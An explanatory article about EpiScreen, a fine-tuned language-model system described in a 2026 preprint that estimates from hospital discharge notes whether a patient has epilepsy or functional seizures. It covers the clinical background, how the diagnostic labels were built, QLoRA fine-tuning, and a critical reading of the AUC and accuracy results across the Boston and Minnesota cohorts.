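# EpiScreen: an AI system that helps neurologists distinguish epilepsy from functional seizures

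## Epilepsy, functional seizures and how doctors tell them apart

Epilepsy and functional seizures, which look epileptic but have another cause, need different treatment, but doctors often mistake one for the other. EpiScreen is an AI system that reads a patient's hospital notes and estimates which of the two the patient has. Its developers at the University of Minnesota, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), described it in a March 2026 preprint, *EpiScreen*, and the medical press reported on it that October. In the preprint, neurologists classified more patients correctly with the system's help than without it.

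### Two conditions that look alike

Epilepsy is a group of brain disorders that cause repeated seizures without an immediate provocation. During an epileptic seizure, many brain cells fire excessively and in sync. The latest classification from the International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE), the field's main professional body, sorts epileptic seizures into four classes (Beniczky and Trinka, 2025): focal seizures, which start in one part of the brain; generalized seizures, which involve both sides from the start; seizures that could be either; and seizures that doctors cannot classify. Bertelli reports in *Understanding the Types of Epilepsy and Nonepileptic Events* (2026) that between 5 and 9 people in every 1,000 in high-income countries have epilepsy. New cases are more common in older adults, in whom stroke and dementia are frequent causes.

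Functional seizures are also sudden attacks that change a person's movement, sensation or awareness, but epileptic discharges do not cause them. *Functional/dissociative seizures* (Hingray, Popkirov and colleagues, 2025), by an ILAE task force, defines them as spells of impaired awareness, altered perception and reduced control over behavior, usually at a time of emotional or bodily arousal. Some patients thrash or shake, while others lie still with their eyes closed. Their responses to people around them range from normal to almost none. Patients experience the behavior as involuntary, which separates the condition from faking. Functional seizures have no specific biological marker, so doctors must recognize them from what patients report and what others see.

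In *Minimum requirements for the diagnosis of psychogenic nonepileptic seizures* (2013), an earlier ILAE group, LaFrance, Baker and colleagues, found that functional seizures tend to occur in people in their 20s and 30s, that three quarters of patients are women, and that up to 70% report some earlier trauma. These facts distinguish groups of patients better than individuals, since many young women with a history of trauma have epilepsy.

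The condition has had many names. Researchers long called it "psychogenic non-epileptic seizures", or PNES, and Zhou and colleagues still do. *How to do things with words*, a summary of two seminars on the naming question, also lists dissociative seizures, non-epileptic attack disorder, pseudoseizures and conversion disorder with seizures. Hingray and colleagues object to "psychogenic" because many patients hear it as an accusation that the problem is all in their head, and to "non-epileptic" because patients learn from it only what they do not have. The two main diagnostic manuals also classify the attacks differently. The American DSM-5 places them under conversion, or functional neurological symptom, disorder, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 places them under dissociative disorders. The task force proposed "functional/dissociative seizures" to fit both, which Valente and Reilly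 (2025) welcomed in a letter to the same journal. American neurologists use the shorter "functional seizures" in their treatment guideline.

That guideline, the American Academy of Neurology's *Management of Functional Seizures* (2025), recommends different treatments for the two conditions. Antiseizure drugs suppress the electrical discharges of epilepsy. According to a review of the guideline, Practical Neurology's *Treatment and Outcomes of Functional Seizures* (2026), doctors should tell patients that these drugs do not work against functional seizures, and should prescribe them only for another reason, such as migraine, bipolar disorder or coexisting epilepsy. The guideline also advises against benzodiazepines, which can cause dependence. Psychological therapy does help. In three randomized trials, patients who received cognitive behavioral therapy or a related treatment, neurobehavioral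 therapy, were more likely to be free of attacks at the end than patients under standard medical care. Evidence beyond the first year is more limited, partly because patients drop out of follow-up. LaFrance and colleagues cite a study in which attacks stopped at once in up to 30% of patients after a doctor explained the diagnosis, though many relapse without further treatment.

### The route to a diagnosis

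A person who has had an attack usually sees a primary care doctor, who refers them to a neurologist for suspected epilepsy. The neurologist starts with the history: what the patient felt before, during and after the attack, how often attacks come, and what else is in the medical record. LaFrance and colleagues call history-taking the cornerstone of the diagnosis but say little is known about its accuracy. How patients talk may also be informative. In studies of recorded consultations, people with epilepsy tended to describe the sensations of a seizure in detail, pausing and starting again as they looked for words, while people with functional seizures talked more about where attacks had happened and what followed. In most of these studies, researchers analyzed transcripts afterwards, and the patients had had seizures for a long time, so the findings do not establish that a doctor can pick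 up the same cues live at a first visit.

Many patients remember little of an attack, so the neurologist also needs a witness. Witnesses are frightened and untrained, and their reports often differ from video recordings. Zhou and colleagues note that phrases such as "generalized shaking" and "unresponsive" appear in the notes of both patients with epilepsy and patients with functional seizures. A phone video helps because an expert can often distinguish the rhythmic jerks of an epileptic seizure from a tremor that a relative would describe in the same words. But relatives usually start filming after the attack has begun, and the confused period after an epileptic seizure can look like a functional seizure. Some phones also record so few frames per second that smooth movements look jerky.

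Doctors use physical examination and laboratory tests partly to look for other explanations, such as fainting, a heart problem or low blood sugar. They can also measure prolactin, a hormone that often rises after an epileptic seizure. A level twice the patient's baseline, in blood drawn 10 to 20 minutes after the attack began, favors epilepsy over functional seizures. LaFrance and colleagues report that prolactin rises after 88% of generalized convulsive seizures but after only 12% of the small focal seizures that leave awareness intact.

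The next test is routine electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, nearly always between attacks. Specific epileptic patterns, such as spikes, are strong evidence of epilepsy, since only about 2% of healthy people or people with functional seizures alone have them. A normal recording does little to rule out epilepsy, because many people with epilepsy have normal activity between seizures. Vaguer irregularities, such as slowing, are common in both conditions, and reading too much into them is a known cause of false epilepsy diagnoses. Brain imaging also can't reliably separate the two conditions, since most people with newly diagnosed epilepsy have a normal MRI scan and a fair number of people with functional seizures have an abnormal one.

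Doctors judge all of these against video-EEG, which continuously records brain activity and video, usually over several days in hospital, in the hope of capturing an attack. If the patient has a typical attack while the EEG keeps its normal waking rhythm before, during and after it, and the behavior fits, the attack was functional. Someone who knows the patient must confirm that the attack resembles the usual ones, and a patient with several kinds of attack needs a recording of each. Most people with functional seizures have one within the first few hours of recording. Flashing lights and deliberate overbreathing, which are routine in EEG laboratories, bring on a typical attack in about two thirds of them.

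Even video-EEG can mislead. Some epileptic seizures, particularly those from the frontal lobe, produce no visible change in the scalp EEG, or muscle activity from the patient's movements hides the change, according to *Psychogenic Non-epileptic Seizures and Pseudo-Refractory Epilepsy, a Management Challenge*. A patient also generally needs at least one attack a week for a recording to succeed, according to *Prospective multicenter cohort study of possible psychogenic nonepileptic seizure cases*, so studies that admit only patients with recorded attacks leave out many milder cases.

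Video-EEG is also expensive. Zhou and colleagues put the cost of a single American admission at more than $15,000, citing a simulation study of home monitoring. They say scheduling and reporting usually take 8 to 12 weeks after referral, based on University of Minnesota hospitals; other health systems may be faster or slower. EpiScreen's developers want to use the notes already available during this wait, before the recording is made. HealthDay's *Psychological interventions may be effective for functional seizures* reports that the American guideline recommends taking histories from both patient and witnesses, and recording every typical kind of attack on video-EEG only "where feasible".

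### How certain a diagnosis is

Because many patients never have a recorded attack, LaFrance and colleagues proposed four levels of certainty for diagnosing functional seizures. Every level requires a history that fits the condition. The levels differ in who saw the attack and what the EEG covered.

| Level | Who observed the attack | EEG evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | A witness, or the patient's own description | No epileptic activity between attacks |
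| Probable | A clinician, in person or on video, who saw typical features | No epileptic activity between attacks |
| Clinically established | A clinician experienced with seizures, in person or on video, without simultaneous EEG | No epileptic activity during a typical attack, of a kind that would show it if epileptic |
| Documented | A clinician experienced with seizures, on video-EEG | No epileptic activity just before, during or after the recorded attack |

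The task force set these four levels by consensus and had not measured how often each one leads to a correct diagnosis. The levels still matter for interpreting research, because a study's reference diagnosis, which it treats as correct when scoring a doctor or a computer, can be at any of them. Prevalence estimates also vary with the level. *A Retrospective Study Reviewing Timing to Onset of Habitual Psychogenic Non-Epileptic Seizures* gives 10.6 people per 100,000 at the documented level, whereas an ILAE survey, *Use of suggestive seizure manipulation methods in the investigation of patients*, gives an overall estimate of 50 per 100,000.

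### Why one sign is not enough

Neurologists have long looked for a single feature of semiology, meaning what a seizure looks and feels like, that distinguishes functional seizures from epileptic ones. Closed eyes are among the best candidates. In the studies that LaFrance and colleagues tabulate, patients had their eyes closed in 34% to 88% of functional seizures and 0% to 26% of epileptic ones. The sign would be nearly decisive if the true rates were 88% and 0%, but a doctor would learn almost nothing from it if they were 34% and 26%.

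Doctors have rules of thumb for duration, but no such percentages. Convulsions that regularly last more than two minutes should make a doctor consider functional seizures, and one longer than ten minutes strongly suggests them. But a long attack is dangerous to dismiss, because it may be status epilepticus, a prolonged epileptic seizure that is an emergency. The same table rates the evidence from primary studies on tongue biting as insufficient and gives no figures for it, although many doctors learn to treat it as a sign of epilepsy.

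Other signs are reliable but uncommon. In these studies, crying during an attack occurred only in functional seizures, and in just 13% to 14% of them. A sign can also be less useful in the clinic than in the monitoring unit. In the tabulated studies, every attack that began during EEG-confirmed sleep was epileptic, but about half of patients with functional seizures say at a first assessment that their attacks arise from sleep. They may look asleep or believe they were. Hospital notes usually contain the patient's account, so any system that reads them has the same problem.

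### The two errors and the patients who have both conditions

Most research on misdiagnosis concerns functional seizures that doctors treated as epilepsy. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of patients referred to specialist centers for presumed drug-resistant epilepsy had functional seizures. The ILAE survey gives 20% to 40% of admissions, and *Functionality of symptoms and interpersonal communication in home video recordings* gives 15% to 30% of referrals. Two individual studies found similar or higher rates, but they counted all non-epileptic attacks, including fainting. LaFrance and colleagues describe one in which 25% of patients at a specialist clinic with apparently untreatable epilepsy did not have epilepsy. Practical Neurology reports another in which re-examination found non-epileptic events in 57 of 122 patients diagnosed with drug-resistant epilepsy.

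These figures are for people whose drugs had failed and should not be applied to everyone with epilepsy. The *Retrospective Study* on timing of attacks does this when it states that 20% to 30% of epilepsy cases are really functional seizures. Since at least 500 people per 100,000 have epilepsy, that would mean 100 or more misdiagnosed people per 100,000, at least twice the ILAE survey's estimate for all functional seizures. Undetected cases might explain part of the difference, but it is more likely that a statistic about specialist referrals was repeated as if it covered all epilepsy cases.

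In *Characteristics of 698 patients with dissociative seizures*, a British study of people with an established diagnosis of functional seizures, 188 people (27%) reported an earlier diagnosis of epilepsy. Neurologists reviewed 179 of those earlier diagnoses. They judged 80 to be wrong and 35 to have been right, at least at the time, and could not tell for the other 64. About 30% of all the patients were still taking antiseizure drugs.

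Both the ILAE survey and *Functionality of symptoms* report that a correct diagnosis is usually delayed by several years, and the latter adds that more than 80% of patients first receive antiseizure drugs. The misdiagnosis may persist partly because the drugs can seem to work. LaFrance and colleagues report a partial or temporary response in about 40% of patients with functional seizures. When attacks return, the natural next step is to raise the dose or add a second drug. The patient suffers the side effects, may have more attacks as a result, and goes without the therapy that could help. The ILAE survey lists deaths among the harms of such treatment.

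Mistaking epilepsy for functional seizures leaves the epilepsy untreated. The dangers, according to Bertelli, include status epilepticus, injury, drowning and sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Such sudden deaths number more than 3,000 a year in the United States, according to *Automated epilepsy and seizure type phenotyping with pre-trained language models*, and the risk grows with the frequency of convulsive seizures. Practical Neurology warns that doctors who rely too heavily on reported signs such as pelvic thrusting will miss epilepsy, especially when it starts in the frontal lobe and produces strange, thrashing movements, but it gives no rate for this error. Patients with functional seizures also have a raised death rate. In a large study of medical records, after adjustment for other illnesses, they died at twice the rate of people without seizures and half the rate of people with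 epilepsy.

Some people have both conditions, and estimates of how many depend on where researchers look and what evidence they require. LaFrance and colleagues give about 10% of patients with functional seizures, rising to as many as 30% among those who also have an intellectual disability. *Risk factors for comorbid epilepsy in patients with psychogenic non-epileptic seizures* (Massot-Tarrús, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives 10% to 22%. At a hospital in Buenos Aires, Rosso, Avalos and colleagues (2021) found epilepsy in 31.5% of 143 patients whose functional seizures had been confirmed by video-EEG. In a review of 460 patients described in Practical Neurology, about 11.5% also had epilepsy with a high level of certainty, 62.6% were unlikely to have it, and the remaining quarter fell in between. A test that can only answer "epilepsy" or "functional seizures" will miss one of the conditions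 in a patient who has both.

### How to score a diagnostic tool

In a group of 100 patients with roughly the same mix as EpiScreen's data, 80 would have epilepsy and 20 would have functional seizures. Epilepsy counts as the "positive" answer. A hypothetical tool recognizes 72 of the 80 epilepsy patients and calls the other 8 functional (false negatives). It recognizes 14 of the 20 patients with functional seizures and calls the other 6 epileptic (false positives). The table compares this tool with a useless one that always answers "epilepsy." The useless tool reaches 80% accuracy because epilepsy is more common in this group, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

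Most tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it means epilepsy. A lower cut-off misses fewer epilepsy patients but mislabels more patients with functional seizures. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on that choice. If every epilepsy patient is paired with every functional-seizure patient, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the epilepsy patient has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Here there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs, so if the epilepsy patient scores higher in 1,440 of them and there are no ties, the AUC is 0.90. A tool with a high AUC can still make many mistakes if its cut-off is poorly chosen.

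| Measure | Definition | Example tool | Always "epilepsy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of epilepsy patients it gets right | 72/80 = 90% | 80/80 = 100% |
| Specificity | Share of functional-seizure patients it gets right | 14/20 = 70% | 0/20 = 0% |
| Accuracy | Share of all patients it gets right | 86/100 = 86% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 80% | 50% |
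| AUC | Chance that a random epilepsy patient scores higher than a random functional-seizure patient (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect) | 1,440/1,600 = 0.90 | 0.50 |

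## How EpiScreen was built from the records of two hospitals

Eight researchers at the University of Minnesota developed EpiScreen and posted the preprint on 30 March 2026. Six of them, including the first author, Shuang Zhou, and the senior author, Rui Zhang, work in the Department of Surgery's Division of Computational Health Sciences. The other two are an engineer and Zhiyi Sha, who is in the neurology department. Zhang, Zhou and Sha conceived the project, and Zhou built the model. Three branches of the US National Institutes of Health (aging, cancer, and complementary and integrative health) and a research center at the university funded the work.

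### The two sets of records

The first set comes from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers about 300,000 people treated between 2008 and 2019. Researchers elsewhere can use it if they accept its terms, and many have. *The word and the way*, a paper on German medical language models, reports that MIMIC-IV contains 330,485 discharge summaries from 145,915 hospitalized patients. A discharge summary is the account a hospital doctor writes when a patient leaves.

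For the second set, the Minnesota cohort, Zhou and colleagues started with the records of 32,660 people whom the university's medical center treated from 2011 to 2024, and kept 10,182 of them after the selection described below. The main text does not give the number of patients excluded at each step. Privacy rules prevent the team from sharing these notes, so outsiders can repeat only the Boston part of the work.

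| | MIMIC-IV (Boston) | Minnesota cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,451 | 10,182 |
| With epilepsy | 2,651 (77%) | 8,011 (79%) |
| With functional seizures | 800 (23%) | 2,171 (21%) |
| Years of treatment | 2008–2019 | 2011–2024 |
| Average age | 52.0 | 49.6 |
| Male | 53.1% | 51.0% |
| White / Black / Asian | 65.6% / 15.9% / 1.9% | 75.4% / 12.1% / 3.0% |
| Average note length, epilepsy | 1,191 words | 950 words |
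| Average note length, functional seizures | 1,225 words | 1,045 words |

About 22% of the 13,633 patients have functional seizures. That share is close to the one among specialist referrals but much higher than in the general population. *Epidemiology of Functional Seizures Among Adults Treated at a University Hospital* cites a prevalence of 2 to 33 cases per 100,000 people. At least 500 per 100,000 have epilepsy, which makes it at least 15 times as common as functional seizures.

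The preprint reports age and sex for each hospital's patients as a whole, not for each diagnosis. Because functional seizures mostly affect young women, a model could partly separate the two diagnoses using age and sex, but readers cannot tell how well. Note length is a weaker clue because, in Minnesota, the notes of patients with functional seizures were only 95 words longer on average, about a third of a standard deviation.

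The team randomly split each hospital's records into 70% for training, 10% for validation (checks during development) and 20% for the final test, keeping the same proportion of the two diagnoses in each part. That works out to about 2,416 Boston records and 7,127 Minnesota records for training. The Boston test set has about 690 patients, of whom 160 have functional seizures, and the Minnesota test set has about 2,036, of whom 434 do. The team also tested each hospital's models on the other hospital's patients, which is a harder test because doctors at different hospitals write differently.

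The main text does not state whether each patient contributed only one note. If some patients had several admissions, notes about the same person could have ended up in both the training and the test set, and a model could then do well partly by recognizing the person. The cross-hospital test also guards against this problem, because the same person is very unlikely to have notes in both the Boston and Minneapolis data.

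### Where the reference diagnoses came from

Zhou and colleagues used the hospitals' own records to label the examples EpiScreen learned from. They first searched for patients with certain codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which American hospitals attach to each stay, largely for billing. They then reviewed the discharge summaries by hand and kept a case only if the main discharge diagnosis matched one of the codes. They merged the detailed codes into two labels, epilepsy and functional seizures.

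The manual review removed people who had come to hospital for something else, such as a patient with long-standing epilepsy and a broken hip. It also caught diagnosis codes that contradicted the doctor's written conclusion. The reviewers did not re-examine that conclusion, so they would miss a misdiagnosis if the code matched it. The main text does not say who reviewed the records or how often two reviewers agreed.

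The preprint also does not say that video-EEG confirmed each case. Some patients probably had video-EEG during their stay, since people with functional seizures often enter hospital for that monitoring. Others may have received the diagnosis from a doctor who heard a description of the attacks and saw a normal routine EEG. The functional-seizure label could therefore mean anything from "possible" to "documented" on the ILAE's scale of certainty.

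EpiScreen learned to predict what hospital doctors concluded, which is usually but not always what the patient had, and its scores measure agreement with those conclusions. Suppose that 10% of the 434 Minnesota test patients labeled as having functional seizures really had epilepsy. A perfect diagnostician would disagree with about 43 of the labels and be marked wrong each time. A model that had learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes would be marked right on those same patients.

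### How reliable the codes are

Researchers tend to distrust diagnostic codes for functional seizures. A team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee decided that ICD codes alone would not be enough to find these patients in its hospital's records, so it built an algorithm that combined the codes with other data. The codes "are not as specific as they are for a lot of diseases", Goleva, one of the researchers, told the center's news service (VUMC, 2021).

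The coding rules are part of the trouble. The current American version, ICD-10, has a code for conversion disorder with seizures or convulsions, F44.5. But HIA's *Understanding and Reporting Pseudoseizures*, guidance from a medical-coding company that cites official advice from 2021, tells coders to use it only when the diagnosis is associated with conversion disorder. If the doctor writes just "PNES" or "pseudoseizure", the right code is R56.9, "unspecified convulsions", which hospitals also use for seizures that nobody has explained yet. The condition has many names, and two patients who have it can get different codes because their doctors used different ones.

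Functional seizures are even harder to identify from diagnosis codes in older records. American hospitals changed from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, partway through the period that both EpiScreen datasets cover. The nearest ICD-9 code, 300.11, applied to every kind of conversion disorder, including paralysis or blindness without a neurological cause.

Fox, Branstetter and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of ICD codes for the identification of patients with functional seizures*, measured how well the codes work. They read the charts of 800 Vanderbilt patients, half from an epilepsy monitoring unit and half from the whole institution, and compared the diagnosis in each chart with the codes F44.5, R56.9, 300.11 and 780.39 (the ICD-9 code for "other convulsions"). They recorded firm diagnoses of functional seizures separately from probable or possible ones, a distinction the codes do not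 make. Jackson-Shaheed, in *A preliminary study on the sensitivity and specificity of administrative data*, checked F44.5 against video-EEG in American veterans, on the grounds that the accuracy of coding still varies even though doctors have a reliable test and international guidelines.

EpiScreen's developers list their codes only in the preprint's supplement. The choice of codes involves a trade-off. A search for F44.5 alone misses every patient whose doctor wrote only "PNES". Adding R56.9 finds those patients but also many people with unexplained seizures, whom someone must then exclude by reading the records. The team's manual review could exclude them, so its labels should be better than raw codes, but it could not recover patients the search had missed.

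### Patients the developers left out

Zhou and colleagues removed everyone with codes for both epilepsy and functional seizures, to keep the two groups distinct. Such patients made up nearly a third of the functional-seizure group that Rosso and colleagues studied. EpiScreen's data therefore included no patients coded for both, and it cannot classify a patient as having both conditions.

The exclusion may also have removed some of the most instructive cases. If doctors treat a woman for epilepsy for five years before video-EEG shows that her seizures are functional, her record may contain both codes, the first of them a mistake. The British study of 698 patients found that such earlier epilepsy diagnoses are common. The main text does not say whether the team searched each patient's whole history for codes or only the codes from a single stay. Searching the whole history would have excluded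 many patients like her, whom a tool like EpiScreen should help, while searching a single stay would have kept most of them.

People with neither condition, such as those who had only fainted, are also missing from the data. Using EpiScreen therefore means assuming that someone has already ruled out these other causes.

### Training the models

A large language model is a program that reads text and gives a score to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The scores depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which the model's makers set by training it on vast amounts of text. Building such a model from scratch is extremely expensive, so Zhou and colleagues took four existing models that anyone can download and trained them further on hospital notes, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending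 patients' notes to an outside company.

| Base model | Parameters | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 32 billion | General |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 32 billion | General, with extra training in step-by-step reasoning |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | General |
| Med42-70B | 70 billion | Medical |

The name EpiScreen therefore covers a family of models. Four base models were each fine-tuned separately on Boston notes and on Minnesota notes, making eight main versions. All four base models date from 2024 or early 2025. They are not fully independent, because DeepSeek made its 32-billion-parameter model by further training a Qwen model, and Med42 was developed from an earlier Llama model. Similar results from all four are therefore weaker confirmation than they would be from four unrelated models.

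The team turned each training record into an example containing the patient's note, an instruction to make the diagnosis, and the correct answer. During training, the model receives the note and the instruction and assigns a probability to the correct answer. The penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. At 0.6 it is about 0.5, and at 0.1 it is about 2.3, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty and moves on to the next note.

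Adjusting all 70 billion parameters would have taken more memory than the team had. Its four Nvidia A100 processors had 80 gigabytes each, or 320 in total. A model of that size takes up about 140 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, and ordinary training needs several times as much. The team instead used Quantized Low-Rank Adaptation (QLoRA), which saves memory in two ways.

The first is to store the original parameters less precisely. QLoRA rounds each parameter to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits instead of 16 and shrinks the model to roughly 35 gigabytes. It then freezes the parameters so that training doesn't change them.

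The second is to put all the learning into small additions called adapters. Most of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. A square grid with 8,192 rows and columns, a typical size in a 70-billion-parameter model, contains about 67 million numbers. QLoRA leaves that grid alone and adds a correction to it, which it gets by multiplying two thin grids together, one with 8,192 rows and 16 columns and the other with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. The thin grids contain only 262,144 numbers between them, 0.4% as many as the full grid. If W is the frozen grid and B and A are the thin ones, the model calculates with

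W + (32/16) × B × A

where 16 is the "rank", the width of the thin grids, and 32 is a setting that controls how strongly the correction counts. A low rank limits how complicated the correction can be. That suits a task like this one, in which the model already knows a good deal of English and medicine and has to learn one particular distinction.

The program went through the training notes three times, one note at a time. At each step it randomly switched off 5% of the input to the adapters, a standard way to discourage a model from memorizing individual examples. The size of the adjustments to the adapters rose during the first 3% of training and then gradually fell. The team did not tune these settings further, so better ones may exist, but there is also less risk that the team chose settings that happened to work best on its test patients.

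The models could read up to 4,096 tokens at once. English medical text usually takes one to two tokens per word, so an average note of 1,000 to 1,200 words fits easily, and nearly all longer notes should fit too. This matters because useful details may appear anywhere in a note, such as a line about a childhood head injury near the end.

### From two scores to a probability

A diagnosis in one word would not be enough to calculate an AUC, which requires ranking patients from least to most likely to have epilepsy. The team therefore looked at the scores behind the word. When EpiScreen has read a note and is about to answer, it has a score for "Epilepsy" and a score for "PNES". A standard formula, softmax, turns these two scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

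probability of epilepsy = e^(epilepsy score) / (e^(epilepsy score) + e^(PNES score))

Here e is the constant equal to about 2.718. Suppose the score is 2.0 for "Epilepsy" and 0.5 for "PNES". Then e^2.0 is 7.39 and e^0.5 is 1.65, so the probability of epilepsy is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 82%. The probability of functional seizures is the remaining 18%.

The result depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of −6.0 and −7.5 also give 82%, even though scores this low mean that both words are poor answers. A patient who had only fainted could get scores like these, and the neurologist would see the same 82% as for a patient with fairly typical epilepsy.

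A reading of 82% means that 82 out of 100 such patients have epilepsy only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. Zhou and colleagues measured AUC and accuracy, neither of which shows whether a model is well calibrated. For example, a model with a perfect AUC could give every epilepsy patient 52% and every functional-seizure patient 51%.

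Even a well-calibrated model would need adjusting for a clinic with a different mix of patients. Epilepsy is 3.7 times as common as functional seizures in the Minnesota cohort, so the predictions of a model trained there should reflect that ratio as well as the content of each note. An 82% probability of epilepsy means odds of about 4.5 to 1. Dividing by 3.7 removes the effect of the ratio and leaves odds of about 1.2 to 1, so the same note would imply a probability of only about 55% in a clinic where the two conditions are equally common.

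### Discharge summaries and the patients EpiScreen is meant for

Zhou and colleagues suggest that, while patients wait for video-EEG, neurologists could use EpiScreen's estimate to decide who needs monitoring most urgently or to avoid giving antiseizure drugs to people who probably have functional seizures. They do not propose EpiScreen as a replacement for video-EEG.

Doctors write the discharge summaries behind EpiScreen at the end of a hospital stay, when they have seen the test results and usually decided on a diagnosis. According to *The word and the way*, the summaries in MIMIC-IV have sections for the patient's complaint, history and physical examination, but also for the course of the stay and the discharge diagnoses. EpiScreen's developers processed the notes to reflect what was known before the diagnosis, and how well that worked has to be judged from the analysis of individual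 sentences. But the text that remains after a section is removed was still written at the end of the stay. A doctor who already believes that a patient's seizures are functional may describe the history differently, and include different details, than one who is still unsure.

The patients in the training data also differ from those typically waiting for video-EEG. All of them were ill enough, or puzzling enough, to be in hospital with seizures as the main problem. One Boston patient whose note appears in the preprint had nearly ten attacks in a day, several of them in the emergency department. A typical person on a waiting list for video-EEG might have an attack every few weeks and a file containing a referral letter, a clinic note and a normal routine EEG. Such a file gives a model less information, and the training data may have included few like it.

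The developers acknowledge that their study used old records, and they plan to test EpiScreen on new patients as they come in. They also say it could save patients roughly the whole 8-to-12-week wait for video-EEG, which assumes doctors would act on EpiScreen's answer immediately. To test this claim, researchers would have to run EpiScreen on the notes available on the day of referral, record its answer, and compare it with the later video-EEG result.

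## How accurately EpiScreen classified patients on its own

Zhou and colleagues tested EpiScreen on the fifth of the records they had kept out of training, which covered about 690 patients from Boston and 2,036 from Minnesota. They tested each version first on patients from the hospital whose notes it was trained on, then on patients from the other hospital. On patients from the training hospital, EpiScreen ranked 88% to 89% of the patient pairs correctly in Boston (AUC 0.882 to 0.891) and 97% to 99% in Minnesota (AUC 0.974 to 0.992), depending on the base model.

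The team ran several other methods on the same patients. The Functional Seizures Likelihood Score (FSLS) is a statistical tool that uses a fixed set of clinical facts. *Quantifying the impact of a computer‐aided diagnostic score on the clinical diagnosis* (Kerr, McFarlane and Allas, 2026) tested it as an aid to clinicians. ClinicalBERT is a much smaller language model from 2019 that specializes in hospital notes. It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the team split each note into pieces and averaged the model's outputs. Both were trained on the same records as EpiScreen. The team also gave EpiScreen's four base models the notes and the instruction without fine-tuning.

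| Method | AUC, Boston patients | AUC, Minnesota patients |
|---|---|---|
| FSLS | 0.695 | 0.944 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.769 | 0.960 |
| Base models without fine-tuning | 0.748–0.813 | 0.848–0.900 |
| EpiScreen, trained at the same hospital | 0.882–0.891 | 0.974–0.992 |
| EpiScreen, trained at the other hospital | 0.829–0.875 | 0.966–0.980 |

EpiScreen's lead was much larger in Boston than in Minnesota. In Boston, FSLS put about 30% of the pairs in the wrong order and ClinicalBERT 23%, compared with 11% to 12% for EpiScreen. In Minnesota, even FSLS got fewer than 6% wrong, which left little room for improvement.

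The team estimated the uncertainty in these figures with a bootstrap, in which a program drew a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculated the AUC. It did this 1,000 times. A standard formula gives a margin of roughly 0.02 either way for an AUC of 0.89 in a group the size of the Boston test set. The four versions of EpiScreen differed by less than that in Boston, so the test there doesn't show which base model is best. Med42's extra medical training made no detectable difference once all four were trained on the hospital's notes. The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty due to which patients happened to be in the test set, not how much the result would change at a third hospital.

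Fine-tuning raised the AUC by about 0.10 at each hospital, from roughly 0.78 in Boston and 0.87 in Minnesota. The preprint calls these gains "absolute" improvements of 13.2% and 11.6%, but those percentages are relative. The improvement is large, though a newer base model might start from a higher score and gain less.

### Results at the other hospital

*Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) cites a review in which only about 23% of papers on machine learning in healthcare used more than one dataset. It also reports that researchers have found large drops in performance when models are tested on outside patients.

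EpiScreen performed only slightly worse on patients from a hospital other than the one where it was trained. Versions trained in Minnesota reached an AUC of 0.829 to 0.875 on Boston patients, a little below the versions trained in Boston. Versions trained in Boston reached 0.966 to 0.980 on Minnesota patients, almost as high as the versions trained there. The preprint's abstract reports the best of these cross-hospital results, 0.875 and 0.980, as its main figures, although the same-hospital results were higher. That was sensible, since a hospital that adopted EpiScreen would be using a version trained elsewhere.

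The Boston-trained versions did nearly as well without any Minnesota notes in their training data. Recognizing patients who had notes in both the training and the test set can therefore explain only a small part of the Minnesota score.

### When the AUC is high and the accuracy is low

Accuracy did not transfer as well as AUC. The versions trained in Minnesota classified 70.0% to 77.0% of Boston patients correctly. About 76.8% of the Boston patients have epilepsy, so labeling every patient as having epilepsy would have been about as accurate as the best version and almost seven points more accurate than the worst.

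Accuracy and AUC can diverge because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would not change the ranking or the AUC, but doctors who followed the model would then avoid major surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer. EpiScreen's cut-off is in effect 50%, because it answers with whichever of its two words has the higher score.

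That cut-off did not give the highest possible accuracy in Boston. A cut-off of zero would have classified every patient as having epilepsy and been 76.8% accurate, compared with 70.0% for this version. An accuracy of 70.0% means about 207 errors among 690 patients. Only 160 of those patients had functional seizures, so at least 47 of the errors must have been epilepsy patients whom the model classified as having functional seizures.

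An accuracy of 77% is unimpressive in this group. The transferred models may still be useful, since their balanced accuracy could be well above the 50% that a program would score by always answering "epilepsy".

In the preprint, the version of EpiScreen built on Llama and trained in Boston had an AUC of 0.978 on Minnesota patients. The Minnesota test set has about 1,602 patients with epilepsy and 434 with functional seizures. The model made only 10 false negatives (epilepsy classified as functional seizures) but 206 false positives (functional seizures classified as epilepsy). By these counts, it correctly classified more than 99% of the patients with epilepsy but misclassified 47% of those with functional seizures. Its accuracy was 89%, but its balanced accuracy was only 76%. The Qwen version made 145 false positives, about a third of the functional-seizure group.

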